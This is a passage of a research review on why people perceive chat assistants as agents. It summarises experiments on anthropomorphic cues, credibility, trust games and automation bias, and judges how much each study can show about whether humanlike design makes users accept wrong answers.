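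The box answered speech, stick claps and flashing lights with exactly the same timing, but most adults described it as having a mind only when it answered speech. Infants likewise followed the turns of a similar object after it had "talked" with a smiling experimenter, but not after it had answered stick claps. They also followed its turns after a playful exchange of hand claps, but this result was not reliable under two other methods of scoring their looks. Beier and Carey conclude that onlookers need to see something resembling a social interaction.

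The adults knew the box was a mechanical object, so they may have been playing along with the experimenter. Beier and Carey reply that adults who saw someone talk to a silent box had the same reason to play along, but fewer did. With groups so small, though, the difference between 11 of 19 and 6 of 20 is not strong evidence.

Someone who takes part in an exchange may need less evidence to see an agent than someone who only watches. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an early study in which two-month-olds smiled and cooed at a toy above the crib that moved whenever they moved their heads, but not at one that moved independently of them. A person using a chat assistant takes part in an exchange that looks like a conversation, so both sets of findings suggest that the user will tend to see an agent.

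Reinecke and colleagues take the infant studies as evidence that language is a cue to agency. But the object in these studies only beeped, and it could get babies to treat it as an agent by responding to their movements. The studies are better evidence that well-timed responses are a cue to agency than that language is.

### The cues in a chat assistant

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study, run between August and October 2024, in which 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 25% rated it machinelike.

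The researchers also asked participants what had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. They drew up categories from a sample of the answers and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to apply them to the rest. About 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, 23% the speed of its replies and 18% how authentic it seemed. Only 9% mentioned intelligence, 6% empathy and fewer than 0.5% consciousness. The percentages include both complaints and praise, so they show what people noticed but not whether it made the chatbot seem more or less human.

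The two most common answers concern how well the replies fit what the user wrote, which is consistent with the infant studies. A chat assistant responds to the content of a message and can refer back to something the user wrote ten minutes earlier. Much simpler programs can also seem to understand. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, mostly turned users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, remarked on "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", in a passage that Reinecke and colleagues quote.

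Any chat window involves turn-taking. Macrine compares a chat assistant with a code-completion tool that uses the same model but suggests code without conversation, and expects the tool to seem much less like an agent. This is plausible, but Macrine's paper is theoretical and does not measure the difference.

Fluency is harder to isolate, because a less fluent model will usually follow the conversation less well too. ELIZA's success suggests that even a little fluency has a large effect. Polished writing can even seem less human, as it did to the Finnish judges who took slang and a missing comma as signs of a person. But an assistant that wrote like an encyclopaedia might still appear to have goals, and so seem like an agent without seeming human.

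Fast replies can also strengthen or weaken the impression that an assistant is an agent. Johnson and colleagues counted a beep as an answer only if it came within a second of what the baby did, and a long silence in a chat would presumably weaken the sense of being answered. But a very fast reply can make the assistant seem less like a person, since no human could write three careful paragraphs in two seconds.

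Removing first-person pronouns from a chat assistant's replies might leave most of its humanlike style in place. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 invented requests to say who was in the wrong in an everyday quarrel. Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person pronouns in 84% of its replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12%, yet GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest of the four on automated measures of warmth and humanlike style. The study had no human participants, so we do not know which model people would have found more like an agent. Cohn and colleagues (2024), cited by Macrine, found in an experiment with 2,165 people that a synthetic voice made a chatbot seem more humanlike, while the effects of first-person pronouns on trust varied with the context.

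Schimmelpfennig's team tested names, timing and warmth in a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, using the same version of GPT-4o. One chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. Another expressed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. A third had both sets of features, and a plain version had a robot emoji. On a five-point scale, participants rated each of the first two about 0.2 points more humanlike than the plain version, and the third 0.39 points more humanlike.

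Because the researchers changed several features together, the effect of a name alone cannot be isolated. The effects are small given how much they changed, possibly because the plain version already gave fluent and relevant replies. Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text chatbots, summarised in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026), also found that humanlike cues had a small average effect on people's social responses.

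What an assistant writes about itself may matter more when people judge whether it has feelings. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which emotional tone, autobiographical remarks and admissions such as "I might be wrong" led people to attribute more experience to language models. The effect of such admissions is awkward for designers, who may add them to make users more cautious.

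Users also bring out some of these cues. *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools* (2025) found that assistants produced more humanlike expressions when prompts contained social and emotional content. Reinecke and colleagues point out that Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, asked it questions that assumed it was. A user who already suspects that an assistant has a mind may therefore get replies that seem to confirm it.

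### What did people mean by "conscious"?

After four-minute chats about food in the ten-country study, 90% of participants rated GPT-4o as intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. By "conscious", participants could have meant only that the chatbot was alert to what they wrote, as a patient who answers a paramedic's questions is conscious. Some may have come to believe that the program has experiences, but it would be surprising if three quarters of them did after such a short chat.

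Other participants may have liked the chat and rated everything favourably. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked about ten attributes, and on each one the largest group of participants chose the humanlike side of the scale. The questionnaire was also in nine languages, whose words for "conscious" may not mean exactly the same thing. The researchers themselves suggest that asking about consciousness may put the idea into people's heads.

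Other ways of asking give much lower figures. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment rated language models low on mental capacities, although those ratings average many capacities and come from different people. In Schimmelpfennig's second experiment, participants rated the warm, named chatbot as more humanlike than the plain one but no more conscious. If they had been thinking of feelings when they answered the consciousness question, the chatbot's expressions of empathy might have raised the rating, unless it was already near the top of the scale.

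The free answers show which cues people noticed, but very little about what they concluded from them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from these answers that people find chatbots humanlike because of how they write and respond, and not because of an illusion of sentience. Anyone asked how they know that a caller is a person will mention the voice or something the caller said, and hardly anyone will mention the caller's consciousness.

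### Misfire, habit or expectation

There are three main explanations of why people respond this way to something they know is a program. They differ most clearly on how knowledge and experience should affect the response.

| | Misfiring agency detection | Social habits | Macrine's "Embodied Hijack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the response | A readiness to report agents on weak evidence | Ways of dealing with people, carried over to machines | An expectation that fluent, responsive talk comes from a living being |
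| When it should be strongest | When it is unclear what is there | When the technology is new to the user | When the conversation is most fluent and responsive |
| Effect of knowing that it is a program | Should weaken it | Little at first, because habits are unthinking | Little or none |
| Effect of long experience | Depends on what the user comes to expect | Should weaken it | Little or none |

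Reinecke and colleagues, who favour the first explanation, compare the present state of AI to the misty virtual forest in which Andersen's participants reported beings that were not there. Experts disagree about whether language models are tools or agents, so the case is unclear and users fall back on their expectations. But the mist made it hard to tell whether anything was there at all, while a chat user can see the replies and is unsure only what kind of thing produced them. The laboratory evidence for HADD is also thin, and a detector that is triggered when evidence is poor does not readily explain an impression of agency that seems to depend on good replies.

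Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues proposed that people carry social habits over to machines, an idea they called "computers are social actors". In their best-known experiment, published in 1994, Stanford students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching but never called itself "I". Students who evaluated the computer on that same machine gave it an average score of 5.6. Those who answered identical questions on a machine in the next room gave it 4.5, as if they felt freer to criticise it there. According to *Talking body*, the same group also found that people preferred computers that flattered them and applied gender stereotypes to computers.

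The 1994 experiment had only ten students in each group. Heyselaar repeated it in 2022 with 132 people in the Netherlands and found no difference, with an average of 5.7 on both machines (*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, 2023). Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in the early 1990s and no longer is. A simpler possibility is that the original result was a fluke. Heyselaar also mentions that people today may assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite on both. Consistent with this, both groups scored the computer as highly as the polite students did in 1994, but a comparison of samples 30 years apart is weak evidence.

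*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still apply to chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. But if novelty causes the effect, it should fade with chatbots too. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people gradually develop separate habits for machines, replacing the ones they learned with humans. *One size fits all?* reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, which counts against the original theory. However, people could treat robots less well than humans and still treat them as more than objects.

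The evidence is mixed on how experience with AI affects whether it seems like an agent. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable and believable each time. In the ten-country study, heavy and light users of AI found GPT-4o equally humanlike. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), whose survey Chiarella and colleagues discuss, found that people more familiar with such systems attributed more consciousness to them. But people who sense a mind in an assistant may choose to use it more, so this finding does not rule out a novelty effect.

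Macrine notes that until recently only living beings could keep up a fluent conversation. Puppets, letters and recorded voices all had a person behind them, and none could keep answering without one. Human brains therefore came to treat fluent conversation as almost certain evidence of a living speaker. On this view, a chatbot still seems like an agent to people who know it has no inner life, because knowing this does not remove the expectation. Macrine aims to explain deeper responses, such as feeling reassured when a chatbot seems to listen, rather than habits such as typing "please".

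To test this, Macrine proposes having people use two systems built on the same model, one that uses only text and one with a synthetic voice and first-person speech. Participants would first confirm that neither system is conscious. If the hypothesis is right, they should give similar answers about whether each system has a mind but behave differently while using them, for instance in how much they disclose and how quickly they correct errors. The ten-country study can't replace this experiment. Its participants rated a chatbot humanlike even though they knew what it was, but a program that chats pleasantly about food is like a human in some respects, and people can say so without being mistaken about what it is.

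Reeves and Nass made a very similar argument in the 1990s. They held that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so everyone, including experienced users, responds socially to computers. Heyselaar's result should make us wary of such arguments. Macrine can fairly reply that a desktop computer with stock phrases never held a fluent conversation. But if that difference matters, the students' politeness in 1994 does not support the hypothesis either.

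The expectation may be learned rather than evolved. A child who has heard fluent talk only from people has good reason to expect a person behind it. If so, the expectation should be weaker in children who grow up with talking machines, and the hypothesis would differ much less from the theory about habits.

### Is it over-detection?

Whether users over-detect agents depends on what kind of agent they think they have detected. An assistant asked to plan a week in Jamaica on a fixed budget may list hotels, drop the ones that cost too much and look for others. A user who says the assistant is pursuing a goal is not obviously mistaken. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. He nevertheless came to regard chatbots as dangerous "counterfeit people".

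Macrine accepts that language models solve problems in a goal-directed way, but denies that they have goals of their own, because their objectives come from outside and nothing they do affects their own survival. By this standard, a bacterium counts as an agent but a chat assistant doesn't. Someone who defines agents by their behavior will draw the line elsewhere, and experiments on users can't settle which definition is better. Macrine leaves open whether systems with lasting memory or access to tools are agents. Ferrario and colleagues list both as features that conversational systems can have.

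People can see an assistant as pursuing a goal without thinking that it feels anything. A chess program plays to win, but hardly anyone supposes that it enjoys winning. Similarly, users who say that an assistant is "looking for a cheaper hotel" need not attribute any experience to it, whereas those who say that it is sorry for recommending the wrong one seem to attribute both regret and responsibility. A philosophical paper on chatbot apologies, *beyond bullshit*, argues that there are reasons to doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise. Philosophers also disagree about whether chatbots understand what they write. John Searle's argument that giving the right answers is not enough for understanding applies directly to them, but many philosophers reject it.

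Observers can also easily read too much into users' behaviour. Ayad and Mitra argue that anyone who asks a chatbot who was in the wrong in a quarrel is implicitly treating it as human, because only humans can make moral judgements. But the user may just want to know what most people would think, and could consult an etiquette guide for the same reason.

Chiarella and colleagues say that people over-attribute consciousness to language models, but they also say that they are not trying to decide which systems are conscious. These positions are hard to reconcile, because people over-attribute consciousness only if the models have less of it than people think. Their criticism of people's reasons is stronger. People give great weight to language and little to bodies, senses and signs of pain, so they credit chatbots with experience while doubting that fish have any, even though fish learn to avoid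 harm. This criticism would hold even if some language model turned out to be conscious. People's doubts about fish also count against the view that people are generally too ready to see minds.

Researchers can look for one kind of error without first deciding what an assistant is. If two groups use the same model through interfaces that differ only in how they present its replies, and one group credits the model with more understanding, at least one group must be wrong. Schimmelpfennig's second experiment comes close to this comparison, although the instructions that made the chatbot warmer also changed what it wrote. Participants did not rate the most humanlike version as measurably more intelligent or competent than the plain one. Both versions were chats, so the experiment did not measure the effect of presenting the same information in a conversation rather than on an ordinary page.

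## Do users rely more on an assistant that seems like an agent?

People find false statements somewhat more credible in a conversation than on an ordinary page. There is much less evidence that they act on those statements more often, or that the statements seem more credible because people feel they are dealing with an agent. People who think an assistant is intelligent tend to be more willing to follow its advice, but this willingness is hardly related to whether they think it is humanlike or conscious.

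### The same words in a chat and on a page

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave people identical answers in one of three forms: a Wikipedia entry, a screen recording of ChatGPT typing, or a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The researchers had prepared the answers, on subjects such as appendicitis and the Titanic, and had planted two to four errors in half of them. Some errors took knowledge to spot, but others were contradictions that a careful reader could catch, such as advice to make loud noises on meeting a wolf so that it would not notice you.

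In June 2023, 556 people in the UK rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable six of these answers were. In October 2023, another 666 people rated four of them. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones when they heard them from Alexa than when they read them in the encyclopedia. They also did worse with ChatGPT than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but in the first the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.21). Removing the brand names for half of the second group did not change the results.

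Participants also rated how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, the average was 3.7 out of 7 for ChatGPT and 2.5 for Wikipedia, even though people write Wikipedia. Participants who felt this more strongly found the answers more credible, as the agency detection argument predicts. But they reported the feeling after rating all the answers, so answers they thought were good may have given them the impression of an intelligent author. The ChatGPT recording also revealed its text gradually, which may have made sentences harder to compare and contradictions harder to notice, whether or not the viewer sensed an agent.

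Participants in these experiments didn't have to use the answers for anything. When asked, about 7% in each experiment said they had looked up at least one of the facts during the study. The format had no detectable effect on how many people did this, but with so few people checking, only a large effect would have been detectable.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports a Polish experiment in which 405 people saw four short health texts as screenshots of a news article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two of the texts were true and two were false, including one that recommended that people treat themselves with their own urine. The table shows average credibility on a five-point scale.

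| | News article | ChatGPT conversation | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| True texts | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| False texts | 2.17 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Only the false texts gained credibility, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity (d′) than a shift in response bias (c). People were worse at noticing when the conversation was wrong. The indiscriminate trust that Reinecke and colleagues fear would be a shift in response bias, and it should raise credibility in both rows of the table.

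People's judgement was weakest in the forum condition, where a reader who senses a person behind the post is right. Whatever weakened judgement in the ChatGPT condition may therefore have little to do with over-detecting agents. It may also have little to do with conversation. The forum post carried a username that hinted at medical expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. People may also hold news articles to a higher standard, and so react more strongly when one recommends urine. Two false texts are too few to separate these possibilities.

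*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of format. About 600 people were shown the same texts in an imitation of ChatGPT, in an imitation of Wikipedia, or as plain text. The three groups found the texts equally credible and made similar numbers of mistakes when answering questions about them. Anderl and colleagues suggest that this version of ChatGPT did not feel enough like a conversation. The study also compared human-written texts with texts by a language model, but it did not compare true texts with false ones. If format matters mainly for false statements, as it did in Poland, the study could easily have missed the effect.

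Conversation can even make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, and some did not get its inspection grade. Those participants reacted more negatively to the missing grade, and mentioned it more often, when the description was a conversation than when it was a listing on the review site Yelp. People can easily overlook a gap in a table, but in conversation they may wonder why a speaker left something out. A user who treats an assistant as a conversational partner might therefore become suspicious of evasive answers while becoming less critical of fluent ones.

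### Voices, pronouns and a chatbot called Tobi

Other researchers have varied how humanlike the conversation is. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) built an imitation of a language model that gave all 2,165 participants the same answers to 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. The answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

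The voice made the system seem more humanlike and led people to rate its answers as more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" did not make the system seem more humanlike. It led people to rate answers about medication as more accurate and answers about careers as less accurate, perhaps because "I" makes career advice sound like an opinion. But this was a very small change, one pronoun in a stock phrase that people may have stopped reading after a few questions.

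This experiment also illustrates why correlations are unreliable evidence on this question. Participants who saw the system as more humanlike rated it as much more trustworthy, but adding a voice made the system more humanlike without changing its trustworthiness rating. The correlation probably exists because some people think better of technology in every respect than others do.

The effect on perceived accuracy seems to be real. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two cues on 1,530 American adults. According to Google Research's summary, the voice again raised both human-likeness and perceived accuracy, and "I" again had no general effect. It is less certain that the voice works by suggesting an agent. Anderl and colleagues cite earlier findings that people generally believe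 what they hear more readily than what they read, which they attribute partly to listeners being unable to go back over a sentence. That explanation doesn't fully fit Cohn's participants, who could reread the text, but a voice may still have drawn their attention away from the details.

The best behavioural evidence that a humanlike manner increases reliance comes from an investment game in Shanghai, reported in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026). In October 2024, 132 students received 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and decided how many to invest in digital art on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. For some students, Tobi behaved like a friend, used "I" and chatted informally. For others, it behaved like a servant and addressed them as "master". The researchers made the investments lose money in rounds four and six. Students with the friendly Tobi invested more,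 and their investments were steadier after the losses.

The players had something at stake, since the best of them could win a bonus. But the experiment compared two kinds of agent, a servant and a friend, rather than an agent with a tool. Research assistants in a nearby room also typed Tobi's messages, with no language model involved, so any student who sensed a person at the other end was right. The result supports the narrower claim that people take more risks on the advice of someone who treats them as an equal.

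Friendliness may also explain why human-likeness and trust often go together in surveys. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy, roughly the ability to grasp what someone is thinking, predicted both how humanlike a model seemed and how much people said they trusted it. A warm chatbot could therefore score highly on both without either causing the other. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness.

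### Would you give a chatbot your money?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment tested cause and effect on a larger scale, with 2,400 people in six countries. Participants played a trust game with the version of GPT-4o they had just chatted with. The versions ranged from a plain one to one with a name and a warm manner.

Each player had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the chatbot could then return points to the player. For example, a player who sent 60 points would finish with 130 if the chatbot returned half of the resulting 180, but only 40 if it returned nothing. The researchers measured trust by the number of points the player sent.

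Players sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the plain one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A statistically insignificant result may just mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which found that the true difference was reliably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Stated trust did not rise overall either.

The experiment still does not rule out a modest link between human-likeness and trust. The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher than the plain one on the five-point human-likeness scale, which is only about a third of a standard deviation because people's ratings varied widely. If each standard deviation of human-likeness raised the amount sent by a quarter of a standard deviation, the most humanlike chatbot would have received only about 0.08 standard deviations more than the plain one. That is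 within the margin of error, which is about 0.11 either way with 600 people per version. The result does count against a link twice as strong.

The game itself is a bigger problem when applying the result to wrong answers. Players decide whether to send points based on how generous they expect the chatbot to be, and there is no statement to believe or check. Someone could think GPT-4o infallible on geography and still send it nothing. The researchers also told players that the chatbot was motivated to maximise its own points. A player who took it for an agent with that goal would have had good reason to send less, which could have cancelled out any goodwill from its friendly manner. The experiment is good evidence that friendliness does not make people generous towards a chatbot they believe to be selfish, but it offers little evidence on whether friendliness would make them believe what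 the chatbot says about Port Royal.

People did send the humanlike chatbot more messages. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, meaning the average user of the most humanlike version sent more messages than about 60% of those using the plain one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat this as engagement. But the warm chatbot was instructed to ask friendly follow-up questions, which people tend to answer. It also wrote more, which may have prompted longer replies.

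Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, humanlike design raised stated trust and made people more willing to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with a name and informal style but no added warmth lowered both. The researchers rightly call these results exploratory. Each version had only about 100 people per country, and comparing three humanlike versions on six outcomes in six countries produced 108 estimates. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would be statistically significant by chance.

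The friendlier chatbot did not earn more trust than the plain one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that participants also did not think it more competent or more in agreement with their values. If trust depends on those judgements, a change of manner that does not affect them should not affect trust. Their experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because no version of the chatbot changed how competent it seemed. Two other studies provide more direct evidence.

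### Credit for intelligence, credit for feelings

The first is Colombatto and colleagues' experiment using questions about the populations of countries. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT trusted it more in general but were no more likely to take its advice. The researchers also asked about 20 mental capacities. Ratings of capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory averaged 59 out of 100, and each extra ten points was associated with about three percentage points more advice-taking. Ratings of feelings such as happiness and guilt averaged 12, and people who gave higher ratings took slightly less advice.

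Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and therefore trust it less for facts. Consciousness would then have no clear effect on trust, because people associate it with both intelligence, which raises trust, and feeling, which lowers it. This is plausible across a population, but the researchers also expect that feelings could count in an adviser's favour on personal matters, as when someone deciding whether to leave a partner wants advice from a being that knows what heartbreak is like.

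This evidence is correlational, because nobody can randomly assign people to believe that ChatGPT is intelligent. People who know little geography may both admire ChatGPT's knowledge and defer to it, in which case their ignorance would explain the link.

Taking more advice was not clearly a mistake in this experiment either. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time. Since each question had only two possible answers, the advice must have been right in about half of the disagreements, so switching to it made little difference to accuracy on average. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose only to 63.1%. These averages imply that they accepted roughly 60% of the right advice that contradicted them and 57% of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad (d′ below 0.1). They also became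 no more cautious over the 40 questions, but they were never told which answers were right. The experiment therefore measured who defers to ChatGPT when deferring does not lower accuracy on average.

In the other study, Chen and colleagues manipulated beliefs directly with three videos based on Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism, its purpose or its intentions. The machine video explained how a language model produces text, the tool video described the tasks the model is good for, and the companion video presented the model as a possible social partner. All three were under five minutes long and shared a narrator, an introduction and an account of how models learn from data.

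The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale, and of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. The effect was much the same in a new group nine months later. Some other attempts have had less effect. In the poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) reports that 529 people attributed the same mental capacities to language models whether a news story described the models in humanlike or computational terms.

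Even so, people who watched the companion video agreed with GPT-4o's answers only 0.8 percentage points more often than people who saw no video, with a margin of error of more than three points either way. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated language models one point higher on cognitive capacities were about three percentage points more likely to agree with an answer, while ratings of emotional capacities made no detectable difference. If the link with cognitive capacities is causal, the half-point rise in those ratings from the companion video should increase agreement by about one and a half percentage points. The observed result is compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect.

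A model's answers may also change what people believe about its mind. Some participants rated the models' mental capacities only after answering the eight questions, in which half of the models' answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Among participants who had seen the companion video, cognitive ratings averaged 5.41 after the questions and 5.83 before them. The difference was similar in the tool group. A few minutes of unreliable answers reversed much of the video's effect on how intelligent the model seemed, but hardly changed ratings of its emotions.

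### Seeing a machine, or knowing how it works

The machine video did affect reliance, but only on answers that contradicted themselves. One such answer stated both that Jamaica had completely banned diving at Port Royal and that licensed companies took tourists diving there. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones. Among those who saw the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. Their overall agreement was about the same as everyone else's, but it depended more on whether the answer was consistent.

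Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking of language models as machines may keep users vigilant. If it does, the reason is probably not that users stop seeing an agent, because the machine video did not lower the mental capacities people attributed to language models, compared with no video. The video also explained how a model produces text, and someone who has just learned this may be less surprised by a contradiction and quicker to doubt the answer because of it. If so, the benefit came from knowing how models work, and a video that called the model a companion could teach the same thing.

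The extra vigilance did not help people get the answers right either. Participants chose the right answer about 45% of the time whether the assistant's answer was contradictory or consistent. Vigilance could not have helped in this study, because the researchers had made half of the answers of each kind correct. In ordinary use, an answer that contradicts itself is presumably more likely to be wrong, so the same vigilance would be useful.

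Neither of these studies gave people much reason to care whether their answers were right. Chen and colleagues paid participants the same fee whether they were right or wrong about cockroaches in space. Low stakes could hide an effect, because people who don't mind being wrong may accept almost any answer, whoever seems to have written it. An effect might also disappear when the stakes are high enough that people check the answers. The sessions were also short, between four and about twenty minutes, and participants in the video experiments seldom used language models or knew little about them. Someone who has confided in the same assistant every evening for a year may treat its advice very differently, but we can't tell from these experiments.

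### Why stated trust and behaviour come apart

In almost all of these studies, what people say differs from what they do, though not always in the same direction. Anderl and colleagues' participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots, but they believed particular answers more when a chatbot or voice assistant gave them. Chen and colleagues' tool video produced the highest stated trust in the first experiment and the lowest agreement in the second (74%), although the differences in agreement could be due to chance.

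Part of the explanation is that people can hold a low opinion of a source in general and never apply it to the answer they are reading. A question about trust in chatbots reminds them of the chatbots' reputation, including what they have heard about invented facts, while someone reading an answer about appendicitis is thinking about appendicitis. In Colombatto and colleagues' data, the correlation with attributed consciousness falls as the measure gets closer to the task, from 0.25 for general trust to 0.11 for trust in ChatGPT's advice about countries and −0.10 for taking that advice.

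Some of the agreement between survey answers also comes from how people fill in questionnaires. Some people favour the upper end of any scale, so they rate both consciousness and trust highly even if the two are unrelated. Others guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Neither habit affects whether someone changes an answer about Colombia and Germany. These habits alone could produce a positive correlation between two survey questions and none between a survey question and behaviour.

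"Trust" can also refer to an assistant's intentions or to its knowledge. A friendly manner may persuade people that an assistant means well, and they may report this as trust, but it gives them no reason to think the assistant knows Colombia's population. This would explain why experience and warmth are associated with stated trust, while intelligence is associated with taking advice. Colombatto and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp, which found that human-likeness affected people's stated trust in a computerised partner more than their behaviour towards it. Their behaviour depended more on the accuracy of its advice.

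Reliance depends, too, on what else a person has to go on. Most people have some idea which of two countries is larger, and they can weigh it against the advice. Hardly anyone knows whether cockroaches or jellyfish went into space first, so Chen and colleagues' participants mostly agreed with the model, whatever they thought of its mind. A measure of trust that ignores the person's own knowledge will predict behaviour poorly in both cases. (Time pressure, confident wording and other influences on reliance come up in the next section.)

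Cohn's participants said whether they would look for other sources, but they did not have to look for any. Checking an answer takes more time and effort than saying one would, so a voice that did not change their stated intentions might still reduce or increase actual checking.

Behaviour in an experiment can also mislead, because sending points to a chatbot or changing an answer about populations is not much like deciding whether to take a medicine. A better test would give people the same right and wrong answers with different degrees of chat framing, pay them for being correct, let them look things up, and count both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they varied what people heard about language models beforehand and showed everyone the answers in the same form.

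## What else makes users accept wrong answers?

A user can accept the wrong answer about Port Royal without feeling that somebody has replied. They may expect a computer to be right, find its explanation convincing, or know nothing about Jamaica and not want to spend ten minutes looking it up. These reasons could also apply to a search panel or a printed leaflet, so researchers have to rule them out before concluding that the impression of an agent led the user to accept the answer.

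### Expecting the machine to be right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. Researchers worried about it long before chat assistants existed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 1997 paper in which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". One possible cause of automation bias is the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are accurate and unbiased. An assistant that seems more like a person should benefit less from this heuristic, so in this respect the heuristic predicts the opposite of the agency explanation.

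In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to spot lies with the help of an AI system. Those who expected it to be more accurate were more likely to switch to its guess, and people relied on it less when they learned that it was less accurate than they had thought. This looks more like a belief about accuracy that people revise as they learn more than a blind habit. People also don't trust machines more than humans on every task. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged arguments labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. On average, they rated their trust 0.76 points higher under the human label than under the AI label. But the ratings only measure stated trust, and people may think machines are better at facts than at arguments.

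Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how an adviser's record of right and wrong answers affects how much people rely on it. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the fifth question, which the student felt unsure about, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with them. The table shows how many students then switched to its answer. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in the other.

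| GPT-4.5's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students followed the adviser that was always wrong as often as the one that was always right, even though they rated the first as making more mistakes (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting an AI adviser and become more cautious only when they find out about its mistakes.

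In a third experiment, with 420 students, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer to a final question that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Among students who received feedback, 67% switched if GPT-4.5 had been right four times before, and 21% if it had been wrong four times. The students who had seen it be right four times had also learned from the feedback that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Anyone with only that record to go on would have good reason to defer, even when 95% sure of their own answer.

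People may still react too weakly to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone indifferent to risk who expected the same success rate would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions, so they may have bid low because they doubted their skill, but this does not easily explain why their bids fell so little as the number of failures rose.

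Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy things is hard to predict. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers pointed out every failure. In ordinary use, people are more likely to notice an error in a task they could have done themselves.

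### Explanations, sources and contradictions

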